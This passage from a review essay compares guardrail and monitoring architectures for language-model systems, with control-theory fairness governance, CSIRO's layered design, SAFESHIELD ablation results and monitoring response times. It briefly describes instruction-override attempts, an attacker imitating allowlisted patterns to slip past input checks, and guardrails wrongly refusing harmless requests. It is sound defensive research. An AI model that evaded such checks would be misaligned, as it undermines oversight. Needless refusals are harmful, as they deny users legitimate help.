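| 6. Governance | Set the limits and authorise changes | A board decides whether to return to an earlier version |

The first layer breaks fairness into parts, including equal error rates, and writes each part as a constraint:

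|FNR(group 1) - FNR(group 2)| ≤ ε

FNR is the false negative rate, here the share of urgent cases the system misses, and ε is the largest gap in FNR between groups that the hospital will accept. If ε is 3 percentage points and the system misses 4% of urgent cases in one group and 9% in another, the 5-point gap violates the constraint.

Basir then describes the whole arrangement using control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within limits by measuring it and correcting it. A thermostat is a simple case. Basir writes the model as three equations:

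- x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))
- y(t) = h(x(t)) + v(t)
- u(t) = π(y(0), ..., y(t); κ)

The state x covers the model, the software and the staff's habits. It changes over time in response to interventions u and disturbances w, such as a new mix of patients. The hospital can't observe the state directly, so it uses a policy π to choose interventions based on measurements y, which contain some error v. The governance board sets κ, which consists of the thresholds and the list of permitted interventions.

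The aim is to keep four measurements within limits. In Basir's sample scorecard, fairness drift may be at most 0.05 and autonomy must be at least 0.80. Users must rate explanations at least 4 out of 5, and using the system may not take more mental effort than it did at the start. When a measurement crosses its limit, the hospital should choose the smallest intervention that brings it back within the limit. Some interventions are quick, such as sending more cases to clinicians, while others, such as retraining, need the board's approval.

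In Basir's hypothetical emergency department, fairness drift rises above its limit while autonomy falls below 0.80. The autonomy score would be 0.70, for example, if staff accepted 300 of 1,000 recommendations without meaningful review. The board authorises a partial return to the previous model, lowers the uncertainty threshold for sending cases to a clinician, and orders retraining with more data on the affected group.

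This is the clearest route in the three designs from a fairness measurement to a change in a running system, and it names who approves the change. But the drift measure is seriously flawed because it compares the system's current predictions for a group with its predictions at launch. A system that started with a 5-point gap and kept it would show no drift, while retraining that closed the gap would register as drift unless the hospital also reset the baseline. The hospital should trigger interventions based on the gap itself, which the auditing layer also tracks.

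Basir also defines autonomy with two different formulas. One counts decisions that nobody meaningfully reviewed, and the other counts actions that users were forced to take or couldn't reverse. A hospital would need to choose one before setting a threshold of 0.80. The equations can't settle such questions, because nobody has a formula for how nurses will respond to a new warning. Basir presents the model as an illustration without formal guarantees, and leaves working software and trials in real organisations to future work.

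### Guardrails arranged by where they act

Shamsujjoha and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, drew on 32 studies of guardrails to design their architecture for agents, which make plans and use tools as well as answer questions. The architecture is named after the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each layer of protection has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up.

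One proposed architecture arranges guardrails along three dimensions. The first is the quality a guardrail protects, such as privacy, security or fairness. The second is the stage of processing: the prompt, an intermediate result or the final result. The third is the part of the agent involved, such as its goals, memory, plans or tools. A designer can use these dimensions as a grid and look for empty cells, where no guardrail exists. If a pharmacy built an agent to reorder stock, its designer might find privacy guardrails on prompts but nothing to check the agent's plans before it placed an order.

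The architecture also lets designers choose actions other than allowing or blocking. Shamsujjoha and colleagues list 13 actions, including modifying a result, asking a person to approve it, postponing a task until more information arrives, and isolating a component that may be compromised. The pharmacy's agent could postpone an unusually large order instead of cancelling it. A monitoring system records which guardrails ran, the model version, and the time, and can use these records to switch on more guardrails.

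The grid shows where guardrails are missing but not whether the existing ones share the same weaknesses. Shamsujjoha and colleagues assume that they don't, and their architecture has no step for testing this. Guardrails in two different cells might use the same language model and therefore miss the same problems. The paper also defines fairness only in terms of bias in the agent's outputs, so a company could fill every cell without comparing a guardrail's own errors across groups. Shamsujjoha and colleagues left testing in operation outside the scope of the paper and planned to build the guardrails for a scientific research platform.

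### SAFESHIELD and its experiments

Zhou and colleagues built a working system, SAFESHIELD, for small language models that a company can run on its own computers. They invented no new kind of filter. Their argument is that developers already have plenty of filters but little guidance on which component should make which decision, or on what it should pass to the next. They assign each of four decisions to one stage:

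| Decision | Question | In the pharmacy's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | May this request enter? | Reject an attempt to override the chatbot's instructions |
| Routing | Which handling policy applies? | Recognise a message about self-harm and tell the model how to respond |
| Evidence | Is there enough source material? | Find the relevant passage in the medicine's leaflet |
| Release | May this answer go out? | Check the dose in the answer against that passage |

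Three links connect the stages. A rejection at admission stops all later processing, routing determines how the system handles the request, and the release check receives the same source passages that the model used. Each stage also records its decision, the rule behind it and the evidence consulted in a Decision Trace, whether the message passed or was blocked.

Zhou and colleagues first removed whole stages and sent the system 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set.

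| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.25% | 297 ms |
| Without the output check | 0.25% | 286 ms |
| Without the input check | 6.75% | 4,008 ms |
| Without either check | 16.5% | 2,436 ms |
| The model alone | 15.75% | 2,465 ms |

The value of a check depends on what the others have already caught. The output check cut successful attacks from 66 to 27 when there was no input check. Adding it to the input check made no difference, because only one attack was left to stop. Other failures, such as an invented fact in answer to an innocent question, can appear only in the output.

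The researchers then kept every check but cut the links between them. In one test, the system recorded rejections at admission but ignored them. It stopped 54.0% of harmful requests, down from 81.5%, while wrongful refusals barely changed. The drop is unsurprising, but companies do build systems that fail to act on their own checks. TrustyAI's loan monitoring, for example, reports a biased result by default and leaves the model running.

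In the other, more informative test, Zhou and colleagues let the model use its source passages as usual but withheld them from the release check. Across 200 examples, the share of correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. Almost all of the drop came from wrongful blocks, since the system blocked 34.0% of answers instead of 5.5%. The answers it released were about as faithful to the sources as before. A check that lacks the right information can therefore make a service much less useful without making it safer.

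Combining checks also led the full system to block more harmless prompts. On a set of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, it wrongly blocked 21 of the harmless ones (10.5%), compared with three (1.5%) for the model alone. It stopped 88.0% of the harmful ones, compared with 69.0% for the model alone. NeMo Guardrails, as Zhou and colleagues configured it, blocked no harmless prompts but only 52.0% of the harmful ones.

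Zhou and colleagues also assembled a broader test of 600 cases, of which SAFESHIELD handled 498 (83%) correctly. It did best on invented facts, at 97%, and worst on harmful content in answers, at 70%. Its mistakes on harmful content included prejudice presented as science and comparisons between protected groups. The system also blocked all 15 harmful prompts in a test covering five languages. Zhou and colleagues don't break down wrongful blocks by language or dialect, so the 10.5% rate could be much higher for some users than for others. The Decision Traces would make this fairly easy to investigate, because they show which stage blocked each message.

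### Costs that grow with the number of checks

SAFESHIELD's delay of 297 milliseconds averaged less than the model alone because every request in that test was harmful, and the system rejected most of them before the model began to write. A harmless request has to pass through all the stages, and one logged example, a question about the capital of France, took 917 milliseconds. Nearly all of the pharmacy's customers ask harmless questions, so they would face the longer delay. The pharmacy could run several input filters at once and wait only for the slowest, but it can't check an answer that the model hasn't written yet. One of SAFESHIELD's output checks also generates several versions of an answer to see whether they agree, which multiplies the computing needed.

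More checks also produce more conflicting verdicts. SAFESHIELD resolves them at the input stage with a fixed order. A message that matches a list of harmless patterns passes this stage even if the attack detector would have flagged it. This makes decisions predictable and reduces wrongful blocks, but an attacker who learns one of the patterns can imitate it and face only the later checks. Shamsujjoha and colleagues suggest separating hard rules, such as legal requirements, from soft rules that can be overridden depending on context, though the pharmacy would still have to decide which of its rules are hard.

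Updating one component can also invalidate the test results of another. Suppose the pharmacy measured its output filter on answers to messages that had passed the input filter. If the supplier changes the input filter to let more slang through, the output filter will receive answers it has never been tested on, and its old error rate no longer applies. If each of five components changes once a month, retesting the full stack after every change would require 60 tests a year. Recording the version of every component, as Shamsujjoha and colleagues recommend for the model, would at least show which test results are out of date.

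Responsibility becomes unclear for a similar reason. In the example of the five filters, each team could truthfully report a 4-point gap between groups, and nobody would be responsible for the 18-point gap that customers experience. SAFESHIELD assigns every decision to a software component, which helps an engineer locate a fault but doesn't make anyone responsible for fixing it. Basir's design has named roles, including an officer who handles appeals, but none of them is responsible for the combined error rate. A company needs to assign that responsibility to someone with the authority to change any of the filters.

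### The case for a full engineering process

Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, argue that companies should build guardrails as carefully as engineers build software for cars and aircraft, with a full process from specification through design, integration and testing to release. They reviewed three open-source tools, Llama Guard, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI, and concluded that these provide the basic means of building a guardrail but don't show how to build a satisfactory one. Developers can write rules, but the tools apply each one independently, and it is unclear what should happen when rules conflict.

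Requirements often conflict. Measuring fairness, for example, may require customer information that privacy rules discourage a company from collecting. General rules can also be wrong for a particular service. Dong and colleagues note that a filter that blocks words such as "guns" would make a crime-prevention chatbot useless. They therefore want specialists from several fields to define the requirements for each application. For the pharmacy, this might mean that pharmacists, lawyers, engineers and customers agree on what counts as a wrongful block before anyone chooses a filter.

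They recommend testing with the V-model, which pairs each stage of design with a test. The pharmacy would test each filter against its own specification, then the connected filters against the design of the stack, and finally the whole chatbot against what customers need. Testing the connected filters would reveal their combined error rates, which tests of single filters miss.

Where requirements conflict, Dong and colleagues suggest finding the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. Suppose one configuration misses 5% of harmful answers and blocks 6% of good ones, while another misses 20% and blocks 1%. Both are on the front, because each is better on one measure. A third that misses 20% and blocks 6% can be discarded. The pharmacy could add the gap between groups as another measure. The method removes bad options, but people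 still have to choose among the rest.

The argument is persuasive for the design of a whole stack, though the paper is a position statement and does not test the process. The process is less suited to filters that read a written policy, because repeating all of it for every edit would prevent quick changes. A sensible compromise is to use the full process when the pharmacy adds or replaces a component, and quicker regression tests when it changes the policy's wording.

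### Why layers rarely provide a guarantee

Even careful engineering may not provide the kind of assurance people expect from an aircraft. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) argue that most guardrails reduce risk in tests but can't enforce a limit on what a system does. A stack is only as dependable as its individual checks, many of which are themselves error-prone models, and adding many layers slows the system and annoys users. Most checks also judge one message at a time, so they can miss a conversation that goes wrong gradually. For example, a tutoring chatbot's answers might each be acceptable but gradually become too hard for the pupil to follow.

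Ramnauth and colleagues propose an alternative borrowed from robotics, where a separate safety layer can overrule the program that controls the robot. One model proposes a response, and an observer model checks it against written constraints in the context of the whole interaction. The observer can block the response, request a new one or redirect the conversation. Ramnauth and colleagues concede that this doesn't provide an absolute guarantee either, because the observer may misjudge the situation and social norms are hard to write down.

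However, they have used their framework in three real settings: casual conversation, autism therapy at home, and calming pupils in schools. None of the three larger architectures has comparable evidence. Basir's and Shamsujjoha's are only designs, and Zhou and colleagues tested SAFESHIELD on benchmarks, mainly with one small model. Singapore's combination of testing and filtering services is already in government use, but it is much simpler than any of these plans.

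The most reliable protection often comes from outside the stack. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that filters usually can't make an agent safe if it has broad access to tools, and that some controls belong in the design of the system or the way people work with it. If the pharmacy's agent can read stock levels but has no permission to alter prescriptions, it can't alter one even if every filter fails. Restricting permissions doesn't work for harmful text, because a chatbot has to be able to write about doses to be useful.

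### When monitoring reduces risk

A stack that can't guarantee safety needs monitoring to catch what gets through. Ziosi and colleagues point out in their 2026 review of open problems that monitoring mainly detects problems and reports them. It reduces risk only if its signals reliably lead to a timely response, such as human review, restricted access or a return to an earlier version.

Suppose a faulty update makes the pharmacy's chatbot give 100 wrong doses a day, spread evenly, and monitoring detects the fault after an hour. If someone can restore the previous version immediately, about four customers receive a wrong dose. If nobody acts on the alert until the morning shift arrives 15 hours later, about 67 do. The detector performs equally well in both cases, so the pharmacy should measure the time from the first wrong answer to the correction, and decide in advance who may switch the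 chatbot off at night.

The signals can also become less accurate as customers change how they write and suppliers change their models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can trigger the wrong response, and they list how to keep monitoring accurate as an unsolved problem. Similarly, as uses and abilities change, a guardrail that once matched the risk may start to let harm through or block legitimate use. A company that watches only for missed harm will tend to tighten its filters, and it won't know when they block legitimate use unless it monitors for that too.

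Reports from outside the company also often go unanswered. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that only a small fraction of publicly reported AI incidents led to any visible response or correction. They suggest linking each report to a specific remedy, for example by requiring companies to state what they have done to limit the damage or by agreeing on emergency procedures for restoring an earlier version.
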